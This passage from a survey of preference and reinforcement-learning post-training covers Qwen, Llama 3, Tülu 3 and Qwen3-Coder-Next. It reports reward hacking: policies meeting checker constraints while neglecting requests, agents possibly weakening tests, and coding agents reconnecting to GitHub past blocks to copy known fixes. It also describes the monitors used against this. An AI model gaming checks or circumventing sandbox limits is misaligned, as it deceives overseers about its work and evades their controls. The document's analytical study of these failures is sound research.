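For the next generation, the Qwen team replaced PPO with two stages of DPO, described in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). They first trained the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the second, online stage, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a new pair. These pairs therefore always came from the current policy, unlike NVIDIA's.

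With this procedure, the reward model's errors can enter the training data in two ways. An overrated response is likely to become the chosen half of a pair, and an underrated response is likely to become the rejected half, which DPO then trains the policy to avoid. In rejection sampling, mainly the overrated responses do harm. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates 1 percent of responses and greatly underrates another 1 percent. With eight responses per prompt, about 15 percent of pairs would contain at least one of these errors. The team does not say how many responses it drew, how it trained the reward model or how accurate the reward model was.

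Many of Qwen2's fixed preference pairs had more reliable labels. For mathematics, the team paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. For code, it ran the solutions against tests. For instructions with constraints, such as a length limit, it had a model write a program to check the response.

To reduce the alignment tax, the Qwen2 team used an optimizer that merges models during training, instead of averaging finished models as Google did for Gemma. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) tested this approach with online DPO on two Qwen models and Llama 3 8B, and its baselines included a stronger KL penalty. The Qwen2 report does not compare results with and without the optimizer. Its post-training chapter, like that of the first Qwen report, does not mention reward hacking.

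## Llama 3 (2024): six rounds of new preference data

Meta also moved from PPO to DPO between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Unlike NVIDIA, it collected new human preferences in each of six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters released that July as Llama 3.1. Meta writes there that it chose a fairly simple procedure because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale".

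The term "reward hacking" does not appear in the main text of the Llama 3 paper, although Meta had used it in the Llama 2 paper a year earlier. Meta does describe faults in its data, loss and automatic checks, and some of these faults are related to reward hacking.

### One round

To start each round of annotation, Meta deployed several models trained with different data mixes and recipes, and sampled two responses to each prompt from two different models. Annotators held conversations that averaged 3.8 turns. At each turn they chose a response and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen response by editing it or giving the model feedback to revise it. An edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, so a single prompt could yield three preference pairs.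 As the models improved, Meta asked for more complex prompts in the areas where the models lagged.

Meta next trained a reward model on top of the pretrained model for rejection sampling. For each annotated prompt, Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round, and used the reward model to select one. For coding prompts, it sampled from a "code expert", a version of the model with extra pretraining on mostly code. The selected responses went into the supervised fine-tuning data, along with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.

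In each round, supervised fine-tuning appears to have started again from the pretrained model, which was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Meta then applied DPO. It averaged the weights of models from several experiments at the reward model, fine-tuning and DPO stages. The best models then wrote responses for the next round's annotators.

RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* says the reward model "only filters". It selected responses for fine-tuning, whereas in Llama 2's PPO runs the reward model scored the policy's responses while the policy was being updated. Its errors could still reach the policy through the selected responses, but DPO, the last stage of each round, relied mainly on human preferences, which could correct some of those errors.

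### Old data for the reward model, new data for the policy

In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. According to Meta, these batches better match the responses of the policy being trained because they were collected with the best models from earlier rounds.

A reward model learns to score whatever text it receives, so older pairs widen the range of text it trains on. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, keeping every round's comparisons worked best. DPO instead adjusts the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. If an old model wrote them and the current policy would almost never produce either, much of the training goes into text that users are unlikely to see.

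The preference data only approximately matched the current policy, since annotators also compared responses from models trained on other data mixes, and some pairs contained edited text. Meta reports no comparison with DPO on all the data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Meta took the same precaution in its experiments with image understanding. It updated the pool of models that wrote responses every week and dropped batches of preferences that no longer resembled the policy's output, for example after the pretrained model changed. It also let DPO's reference model, π₀, slowly follow the policy instead of staying fixed. Human evaluators preferred the results, but a moving reference no longer limits how far the policy can move in total from its starting point.

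### What changed from Llama 2

| Choice | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in the ranking loss | Used | Removed | Improvements diminished as the data grew |
| Weak preferences | Used, with a small or zero margin | Discarded | None given |
| Reward models | Separate ones for helpfulness and safety | One covering different capabilities | None given |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO after rejection sampling | None; DPO instead | DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval |

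Dropping the margin made little difference, because the margin had improved Llama 2's reward model by only half a point. Meta also kept only the pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" for both the reward model and DPO, so there were fewer grades of preference for a margin to separate.

Llama 2's reward models had done little better than chance on pairs like the discarded ones, so removing them probably made the labels cleaner. However, in rejection sampling the reward model chooses among 10 to 30 responses from one model, and many of those will be about equally good. A reward model trained only on clear differences has not been trained directly on such choices. Meta publishes no accuracy figures for the Llama 3 reward model, so readers cannot tell how well it makes them.

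Meta does not name reward exploitation as a reason for abandoning PPO. IFEval is a good independent test because a program checks the responses instead of a learned reward model. But Meta publishes neither the PPO scores nor the settings it tried. The finding therefore shows which method worked better for Meta, but it is not evidence that PPO had exploited the reward model.

### The settings for DPO

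Meta set β to 0.1, more than 30 times the top of the range that NVIDIA searched for what appears to be the same setting. At 0.1, the training pressure from a preference pair falls to a fifth of its initial strength once the gap in log ratios between the two responses reaches about 22, or 0.08 per token for a 284-token response, the average length in Meta's preference data. Llama 3's DPO stage therefore put much less pressure on the model than Nemotron-4's did to keep widening gaps that were already large.

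Like NVIDIA, Meta added a supervised loss on the preferred response, partly to stop its probability from falling, as it tends to do under DPO. The loss had a weight of 0.2, but Meta doesn't say whether it was summed or averaged over the response's tokens. At the start of training, the DPO term pushes up the preferred response's log-probability with a strength of β/2, or 0.05. The supervised loss is four times as strong as that if it is summed, but only about 1 percent as strong (0.0007) if it is averaged over 284 tokens.

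Meta also removed special formatting tokens from the DPO loss, including the marker that ends a response. With these tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that because the same tokens occur in both the preferred and rejected responses, the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. This is probably the closest Meta comes to describing a policy that satisfies its training objective while its responses get worse.

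### Two quality scores that disagreed

Meta scored its training examples for quality in two ways. The first counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter. In the second, a Llama 3 checkpoint rated general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale, and only examples with the maximum rating counted as high quality.

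Meta reports "high disagreement rates" between the two methods but gives no figures. Some disagreement was inevitable because the cutoffs differed. If the Llama judge gave 60 percent of examples the maximum rating, it would disagree with the reward model on at least 35 percent of all examples, even if both ranked them in the same order. The rest could come from errors in either score. Without human labels for the disputed examples, readers cannot tell from the disagreement which score was wrong.

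Meta kept any example that either method marked as high quality, because combining the two gave the best recall on an internal test set. Recall doesn't measure how many bad examples get through. Suppose each method marks 60 percent of good examples and 10 percent of bad ones as high quality, and their errors are independent. Accepting either mark keeps 84 percent of the good examples and 19 percent of the bad ones, while requiring both keeps 36 percent of the good and 1 percent of the bad. Meta's rule is sensible for a team short of good data, but it doesn't protect against responses that the reward model overrates.

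In the early rounds, Meta also noticed undesirable patterns in its data, such as too many emojis and exclamation points, and wrote rules to remove or modify the affected examples. To correct an overly apologetic tone, it identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced the proportion of examples that contained them. Meta notes that models had written most of the training data, but it does not trace these habits to the reward model or any other specific source. Scoring pairs of responses that differed only in emojis or apologies would have shown whether the reward model favored them.

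### Checks that a wrong answer can pass

For part of its coding data, Meta used tests instead of judgments of quality. It had found that training the 405B model on its own generated data didn't help and could make it worse, so it used execution feedback, the result of running the code, as a "source of truth". Llama 3 wrote about a million coding dialogues, in each of which it solved a problem and wrote tests for its solution, and a program ran both. When a test failed, Llama 3 could correct the code, but it could also change the test to fit the code. Meta kept only dialogues that passed every check.

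About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but later passed, which Meta takes as a sign that the model learned from the feedback. Some may have passed because the model weakened a test, and supervised fine-tuning on those solutions would teach the next version to do the same. But correcting a faulty test is legitimate, and Meta doesn't say how many dialogues involved changed tests, so the size of the risk is unclear.

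A similar weakness appeared in the image experiments, where Meta kept generated solutions whose final answers were correct. Some had wrong explanations, mostly on questions the model rarely answered correctly. Lucky guesses explain this. Suppose the model guesses right 5 percent of the time when its reasoning fails. Guesses then make up about 3 percent of its correct answers if it reasons correctly in 60 percent of attempts, but about 71 percent if it reasons correctly in only 2 percent. Meta therefore discarded questions with a low success rate, then used the reward model to choose among the remaining correct answers.

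### Human evaluation

Meta collected about 7,000 prompts for human evaluation, roughly 10 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 60 percent hard. They covered English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, as well as longer conversations. The development teams could not see the prompts, and only a small group of researchers outside those teams could run the evaluations or look at the results.

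Annotators compared Llama 3 405B with three competitors on a 7-point scale. Meta counted a win only when the annotator rated a response better or much better, and excluded ties. The model performed about as well as a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Its results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed. For example, it beat Claude on English prompts but trailed it in coding and reasoning.

Because the prompts were secret, the developers could not tune the model to them, which made this a stricter test than Meta's automatic comparisons for Llama 2. But as with Llama 2, the evaluators may have preferred the same styles as the annotators who labeled the training data. Meta found that tone, structure and verbosity heavily influenced the results, and adds that it was optimizing for these factors in post-training.

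The published human evaluations also compare Llama 3 only with competitors, so they don't show whether each round improved on the one before. Meta says little about how it identified the "best performing" checkpoint in each round. It is more specific about the last stage of the image experiments, where it stopped training early and chose checkpoints purely by benchmark scores.

Meta also used the reward model, without optimizing against it, to test whether compressing Llama 3 to run faster had damaged its responses. It compared the reward scores of 100,000 responses from the normal model with those from the compressed version. Meta considered the distribution of these scores a better test than benchmarks, because earlier compressed versions had occasionally produced corrupted responses despite strong benchmark scores. Both versions came from the same training, so any habit that the reward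 model overrated would raise both sets of scores, and a difference between them would still reveal damage from compression.

### Later Llama models

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, covers the Llama 3 family up to version 3.3 and describes DPO as the family's method of preference training. With Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta brought back reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses. Meta's announcement, as quoted in the online notes *llama 4*, describes light supervised fine-tuning, followed by online reinforcement learning and then light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information about the models, lists the same three stages.

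Meta's explanation was that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model". According to a longer passage of the announcement, quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), both methods restricted exploration during reinforcement learning and lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta used Llama models to tag easy examples, removed more than half of its data on that basis, and fine-tuned on the harder remainder.

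Llama 2 used a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, but for Llama 4 Meta wanted the policy to move more freely. This is less risky in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer, than when a learned reward model scores it.

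## Tülu 3 (2024): overoptimization measured against distance from the starting model

A few months before Google's Gemma 3 report, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published an experiment on how far training with rewards from answer-checking programs can go before it does harm. The Gemma 3 team also used such rewards but published no similar experiment. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) varied the weight of the KL penalty, recorded how far each policy moved from its starting model, and compared that distance with the policy's average benchmark score. They reported one finding under the heading "Overoptimization Happens".

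Ai2 also released the training data, the code, a reward model and a policy checkpoint from each stage. Outsiders can therefore repeat the last stage from the same checkpoint, which they can't do for Llama 2 or Gemma.

### Rewards from a checker

Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a stage that Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. This last stage keeps the PPO objective but replaces the reward model with a program v that checks the response:

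E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

v(x, y) = 10 if the response is correct, and 0 if it is not

The team settled on 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. It also gave −10 to any response that reached the length limit without finishing. The prompts came from three sources, 29,946 in all:

| Prompts | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set (school math problems) | 7,473 | The last number in the response matches the known answer |
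| MATH training set (competition problems) | 7,500 | The final answer matches the known answer |
| Instructions with added constraints | 14,973 | The response satisfies the constraint |

The team built the third set by attaching constraints of the 25 types in the IFEval benchmark to instructions from its earlier Tülu 2 data, so the policy trained on the same kinds of constraint that the benchmark tests. In mathematics, a faulty argument that ends in the right number receives the full reward of 10.

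The KL penalty is small compared with a reward of 10. A response that is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.69 points at β = 0.1 and 0.007 points at β = 0.001. For a 200-token response, the penalty at β = 0.1 cancels the whole reward only if each token is, on average, 1.65 times as likely as under the starting model. At β = 0.001, the average factor would have to be e^50, so the penalty is effectively absent.

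### The sweep over β

The experiments started from a DPO checkpoint saved during development, not the final one. The team trained on each of the three task sets separately with β at 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, then added 0.005 and 0.001 on GSM8K only. The full sweep therefore covers only school mathematics, with about 13 passes over 7,473 problems.

One of the GSM8K experiments compared two starting points for the value model, a second network that PPO uses to predict how much reward a half-written response will earn. Starting it from a general reward model gave a higher GSM8K score, and higher averages, than starting it from the DPO policy. Tülu 3's last stage therefore still used a learned reward model, though its scores did not enter the reward.

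On all three task sets, the share of correct responses to the training prompts rose, and the policy improved on the matching benchmark. On GSM8K and MATH, however, a larger KL divergence from the starting model did not reliably bring more reward. As β fell, KL divergence grew and the average score across all benchmarks typically dropped, significantly so in the runs with the largest divergence.

Lambert and colleagues note one exception, which they don't explain. In the experiment that added reward model scores to the checker's reward, the largest KL divergence went with the highest average. They also found that the added scores made the averages noisier, so chance is a reasonable guess. Still, the exception means that nobody can use these plots to determine a safe distance.

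A further experiment shows why distance alone is a poor gauge of harm. At the same β, a policy started from the weaker supervised checkpoint reached the same reward on the training problems as one started from the DPO checkpoint, but it moved further. Part of that distance was learning the policy needed to do. Starting from the DPO checkpoint still usually gave better test scores.

The average also understates the damage a little, because it includes the benchmark the run trained for. The final suite has 12 benchmarks, so if GSM8K rises by 3 points, the other 11 can each fall by 0.27 points without lowering the average.

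### The same pattern in preference tuning

The most precise figures on overtraining in Tülu 3 come from the tests that preceded the DPO stage. The team compared methods on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, starting from an early supervised checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. It chose a form of DPO that divides each response's log ratio by its length in tokens, |y|:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − (β/|y⁻|) log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

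The division is meant to counter the preference for long answers that people and models share. As in ordinary DPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. These runs used the same learning rate and batch size:

| β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

With three passes, no run beat the starting model, and the run with the loosest constraint lost 9 points. A single pass at β = 5 gained 1.6. The policy did worse with a looser constraint, as in the RLVR sweep, and with longer training. Here no program had checked the preference labels, and they could be wrong.

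The same tests included two PPO runs against a learned reward model, which scored 54.5 at β = 0.0325 and 55.5 at β = 0.05. The run with the lighter penalty scored lower, but a one-point gap between two runs is weak evidence.

Later in development, the team compared PPO and DPO more carefully by training a reward model on one of its DPO preference mixes and running PPO on the same prompts, with β between 0.01 and 0.05. PPO's average stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times the machine time.

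Lambert and colleagues trained that reward model only once, without tuning it, and they acknowledge that more work could have raised PPO's scores. The comparison justifies their choice on cost, but it is weak evidence of which method is better when well tuned. Because it reports benchmark averages, it also can't show whether the PPO policies had found flaws in the reward model.

### Constraints met, requests neglected

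An appendix to the Tülu 3 paper shows conversations from two of the instruction-following runs. Lambert and colleagues write that at β = 0.01 the policy overoptimizes against the checker and "does not output meaningful content". They present the conversations at β = 0.1 as free of this problem.

The β = 0.1 examples don't fit that label cleanly. All five prompts ask for the length of a pen in centimeters, each with a different constraint. When told to avoid three obscure words, the policy gave a length of 14 to 15.5 cm. When told to write five paragraphs with a divider between them, it wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, and never mentioned a length. When told to make the letter e appear 14 times, it gave a length and added a sentence claiming to have done so, though the letter appears 15 times. When told to use the word "craspedodromous" 25 times, it declined for the sake of brevity.

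*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), later work from the same group, reproduces a more extreme case. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of the word "interview", and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The policy repeatedly printed those five words in bold and gave no calculation or price.

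### Two faults under one name

"Overoptimization" in Tülu 3 covers two faults that need different remedies.

In the GSM8K sweep, the checker accurately awards 10 points for a correct answer, so a policy that earns more points is better at school mathematics. Performance falls on other tasks, which the reward doesn't measure and only the KL penalty protects. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, quality fell on the task that the proxy was scoring. The GSM8K result counts as overoptimization but not as reward hacking, because the policy has exploited no flaw. A more accurate checker would not prevent the decline, but a developer could stop training earlier, hold the policy closer to its starting model, or include the neglected tasks in training.

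For prompts with constraints, the checker judges the constraint correctly but ignores the rest of the request. The flower shop response earns its reward without answering the question, so it is still reward hacking in the ordinary sense. An exploited reward model fails differently, by giving a high score to something it was trained to score low. To fix the constraint case, the reward must also measure whether the response answers the question. A stronger KL penalty might make such responses rarer, but they would still earn the reward.

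The first fault may overlap with a milder version of the second. Tülu 3 models often wrote their reasoning and answers in LaTeX, a typesetting format that MATH often requires, even on another benchmark that didn't require it. This interfered with the reasoning and made the scoring program miss answers. Lambert and colleagues take it as a sign that their development process had somewhat overfitted to MATH. They noticed it while studying the amount of DPO data, so RLVR can't be the only cause.

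### Choosing the released checkpoint

For the final runs, the team combined all three task sets and started from its best DPO models. It evaluated the policy every 100 training steps (every 40 for the 70B model) and, at 8B, chose the checkpoint that performed best overall on MATH and IFEval. Tülu 3 reports no human ratings of the candidate checkpoints. The nearest substitute in its development suite is AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to compare responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts the results for length.

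Some of the 8B runs show what the team gave up. They reached as much as 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks, which pulled their averages down. The released model is more balanced:

| Benchmark | 8B after DPO | 8B after RLVR | 70B after DPO | 70B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
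| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

At 8B, the three benchmarks that RLVR targeted rose by 6.3 points in total, while the other nine fell by 1.6 in total. The gain in the average therefore comes entirely from the targeted skills. (The paper's overview table gives averages of 64.7 and 65.1, because it uses different scores for one reasoning benchmark. The gain is the same.)

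Safety fell the most, by 1.7 points. Nearly three-quarters of that drop came from Do-Anything-Now, a set of 300 prompts that try to talk the model out of its restrictions. The 8B policy handled 69.7 percent of them correctly before RLVR and 62.0 percent after, a difference of about 23 prompts. The earlier DPO stage had lowered the safety average more than RLVR did, from 93.1 to 87.2.

Selecting checkpoints on benchmarks guards against one weakness of Meta's method for Llama 2, which ranked candidates by the reward models' own scores. If a policy learned to satisfy the checker but lost other skills, its benchmark average would fall. But the same benchmarks supplied the published results, so the best of several checkpoints will look slightly better than it is.

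Ai2 checked this with a second set of benchmarks, whose scores the team did not look at during development. On five of these, the 8B model's average rose from 31.9 to 32.4 during RLVR, about as much as on the matching development benchmarks. The gain in mathematics carried over to an unfamiliar test, where the score rose from 33.0 to 35.4. The gain in following instructions mostly did not carry over to 52 new types of constraint, where the score rose only from 23.9 to 24.3, compared with the final model's 82.4 on IFEval's familiar types. The second set has no safety test, so Ai2 could not use it to check the largest loss, which was in safety.

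The 70B run stayed close to its starting model, with a KL divergence well below 1. The team attributes this to a lower learning rate, chosen after a higher one in early trials made the divergence rise sharply and the average reward drop. The strength of the KL penalty is unclear because the paper gives its coefficient, β, as 0.07 in the table of settings and 0.7 in the text. A response that is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model loses 0.48 points at 0.07 and 4.8 points, nearly half the reward, at 0.7. If the larger figure is right, the penalty could explain the small divergence as well as the learning rate does. The paper alone doesn't settle which value was used, but Ai2 also published its training code.

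For the 405B model, the team trained only on MATH problems, with β = 0.05, because the model was already near the ceiling on GSM8K and the constraint data had not helped much in early runs. Computing resources ran out after 75 steps. By then, MATH had risen from 59.9 to 67.3 and the safety average from 85.5 to 86.7, while scores on two coding tests had each fallen by about a point. Safety rose here but fell at 8B, which suggests that the side effects depend on the model and the prompts as well as on the use of a checker.

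### Putting a learned reward back

Lambert and colleagues tested on GSM8K whether a general reward model could cover what the checker doesn't measure, by adding the model's scores to the checker's 10 or 0. The checker alone did better, and the combination gave noisier results, especially in the averages. They advise against using the scores.

Adding the reward model's score to the bonus for a correct answer can make training favor a wrong solution. If the reward model gives a fluent wrong solution 12 points and a terse correct one 1 point, a 10-point bonus raises the correct one only to 11. GSM8K is also a poor test of whether the reward model's score helps, since its prompts ask for little more than a correct answer. In a separate attempt to use a reward model for mathematics, the team had one judge pairs of the policy's own responses during DPO. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all,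 and MATH scores fell.

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, studied the same question on prompts with constraints, where a learned reward has more to add. They built IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks. They then trained the Tülu 3 8B DPO model on prompts with several constraints each, using a checker and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt and needs no value model.

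When trained on the checker alone, the policy became much better at following constraints but lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval 2 score. Pyatkin and colleagues describe this as slight harm, which understates it. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered each prompt with the constraint removed, and it rated the policy lower after training than before on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly to a judge that can't see the constraint, but the flower shop response shows that some of it is avoidable.

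Their correction uses the reward model that Ai2 released with Tülu 3, but in a more limited way than a sum. With V the checker's reward and S the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

The cutoff of 7 is roughly this reward model's average score. The policy can't earn the bonus without satisfying the checker at least in part, and it gains nothing by raising S from 8 to 20, which removes much of the incentive to exploit the reward model. A higher S can still outweigh meeting another constraint. If each constraint is worth 1 point, a response that meets one constraint and has S above 7 receives 2, while one that meets two and has S below 7 receives 1.5.

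| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B DPO | Checker only | Checker and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The combined reward reduced the drop in AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 points to 1.9, but it also lost more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good balance, but it has a serious drawback if the aim is to follow unfamiliar constraints.

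The comparison is also not tightly controlled. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, while typical runs lasted about 2,000 steps and the standard setup used 16 responses. A shorter run with the checker alone might also have landed between the two extremes. To separate the effects, the researchers would have to compare the two rewards at the same distance from the starting model, as in the Tülu 3 sweep.

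For the 13B version of OLMo 2, a later Ai2 model family, the developers kept using checkers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they followed the first RLVR run with one on GSM8K alone and then one on MATH alone, and that the GSM8K score rose after the GSM8K run and both scores rose after the MATH run.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a return to rewards based on learned judgment. An appendix covers the 7B reasoning model, which was trained with checkers for mathematics, code and constraints and two "general-quality verifiers". Over the run, the constraint reward and both quality scores rose, mathematics improved consistently and code fluctuated. KL divergence grew gradually, and responses became longer before leveling off. The developers conclude that overall response quality improved along with the specialized skills. The quality scores can't establish that, because the policy was trained to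 raise them. KL divergence and response length would grow whether or not overall quality improved.

Because Ai2 published its checkpoints and training prompts, other researchers can study the problem from the same starting point. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the Tülu 3 8B DPO model, two small Qwen3 models and the 95,373 constraint prompts that accompanied IFBench. Its proposed correction, CALIF, uses the likelihood of a response's final answer under a reference model. CALIF ignores the reasoning before the answer, so a policy's reasoning can change without registering as drift.

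## Qwen and Nemotron reports of 2025 and 2026: exploited tests, graders and reward models

Alibaba's Qwen team used the kind of rule-based rewards that Ai2 had tested in Tülu 3, and was at first more optimistic about them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that well-designed rule-based rewards assess correctness with high precision, "preventing issues like reward hacking". It cites the Tülu 3 paper for the use of rules in instruction following, although that paper's appendix shows policies that satisfied the rule and neglected the request. Within a year, the Qwen team reported that agents had passed its tests by looking up the answers.

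### Three kinds of reward in Qwen3

The largest Qwen3 models went through two stages of reinforcement learning. The first used GRPO on 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The team reports that training reward and validation performance improved together throughout the run.

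The Qwen team also kept the policy's entropy stable or slowly rising, which it presents as a way to keep training stable, not as a defense against reward hacking. It is still a sensible precaution, because a fall in a similar measure often coincided with the peak in quality in the DPO experiments by Shi and colleagues.

The second stage covered more than 20 tasks and used three kinds of reward:

| Reward | How it scores a response | Advantage the team gives | What the team writes about reward hacking |
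|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program checks it, for example for a required format | High precision | Well-designed rules prevent it |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares it with the reference | Accepts correct answers in unexpected formats | Nothing |
| Learned reward model | A model trained on human preferences gives it a score | Handles more kinds of prompt and improves helpfulness | Nothing |

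The team therefore mentions reward hacking only for the kind of reward where it expects none. Gao and colleagues showed that policies can overoptimize learned reward models like the team's, and the team describes no safeguard against this. The judge with a reference answer is probably harder to exploit, because the reference limits what counts as correct, but a policy could still learn phrasing that the judge accepts too easily. In describing these rewards, the team gives no accuracy figures for the reward model or the judge and no weights for combining the three.

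Six smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these stages. The team trained them to imitate Qwen3-32B or the 235B model, so they could have picked up any habits the larger models learned from the rewards. Outside researchers mostly experiment on the smaller models.

### How exploiting a test differs from exploiting a reward model

The Qwen team trained its coding models on longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. It reads the files of a software project, runs commands and edits the code to fix a reported problem. A program then tests the result, and the model earns the reward if the tests pass.

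A policy exploits a learned reward model by finding text that the model overrates, and new preference data on such text can correct the scores. A test suite gives the same result for the same code even if the policy's style changes, so it doesn't become outdated in the way Meta described for Llama 2's reward models. But it covers only the behavior its writer thought to test, and the agent works in the same environment as the tests. The agent can write code that handles only the tested cases, alter the tests, or copy a finished solution it finds.

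Copying an existing fix is the hardest exploit to detect because the code is correct. Even a careful human reviewer would approve it if they judged only the result. But the policy has learned to look up fixes, which doesn't help a user whose bug nobody has fixed yet.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next: agents that looked up the fix

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The team built many of the training tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It restored each project to its state before the change and used the tests that came with the change to judge the agent's fix. The real fix is often public, so an agent with network access may be able to retrieve it.

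Earlier researchers had found that a project's stored history could reveal later changes, so the Qwen team removed the usual routes to that history before training. Late in training, some agents regained access by reconnecting the project to GitHub, and others downloaded its history separately. To the team's knowledge, nobody had reported this behavior before.

The team kept network access on, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, but blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a keyword for network access. When it blocked a command, it told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team then read trajectories, the full records of an agent's actions, and concluded that the improved blocker had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking.

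This account of an exploit in an open-weight model's training is specific and credible. The team plots benchmark performance over training with and without the blocker, but the text gives neither a hacking rate nor the number of trajectories the team read. If 1 percent of trajectories still contained an exploit, a reader of 100 randomly chosen ones would find none about 37 percent of the time. A keyword rule also blocks only the routes its designers anticipated.

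Exploitation also occurred while the team was building the tasks. It used agents to write the scripts that distinguish a broken project from a fixed one, and some agents took superficial shortcuts. The team filtered out scripts that didn't work and trained a dedicated model to build better environments.

Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 70.6 to 71.3 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, depending on the agent software. For all the models it compared, the team removed the standard routes to the project's history, a protection that had proved insufficient late in training. It is unclear whether the team also used its blocker in these tests.

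### Monitoring the whole trajectory

The Qwen team published hacking rates three months later in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The rates are for Qwen-Turbo, an internal model that is not an open-weight release, rather than for Qwen3-Coder-Next. But the tasks are of the same kind and the exploits are similar.

The team first checked which suspicious behaviors correlated with success. With the known leaks closed, Qwen-Turbo passed the tests in 59.99 percent of trajectories on its training tasks. The pass rate was 41.47 percent when the agent interfered with the evaluation program and 72.34 percent when it retrieved a finished solution, which happened in only 4.32 percent of trajectories. These are correlations, and agents may retrieve solutions more often on some kinds of task than on others. But they suggest that closing leaks in advance had removed the benefit of tampering, though not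 of looking up answers.

The team then added a monitor that checks each trajectory against a list of suspicious patterns and penalizes trajectories that match during training. After each training interval, an agent reviews a sample of trajectories, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new recurring exploit to the list.

The table gives the percentage of tasks the model passed, with and without a flag from the monitor. The last column is the sum of the two.

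| Benchmark | Training | Passed, not flagged | Passed, flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Without monitor | 36.49 | 41.35 | 77.84 |
| | With monitor | 64.98 | 0.70 | 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Without monitor | 50.73 | 23.76 | 74.49 |
| | With monitor | 66.33 | 0.84 | 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Without monitor | 33.43 | 20.61 | 54.04 |
| | With monitor | 50.27 | 0.13 | 50.40 |
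| Average | Without monitor | 40.22 | 28.57 | 68.79 |
| | With monitor | 60.53 | 0.56 | 61.09 |

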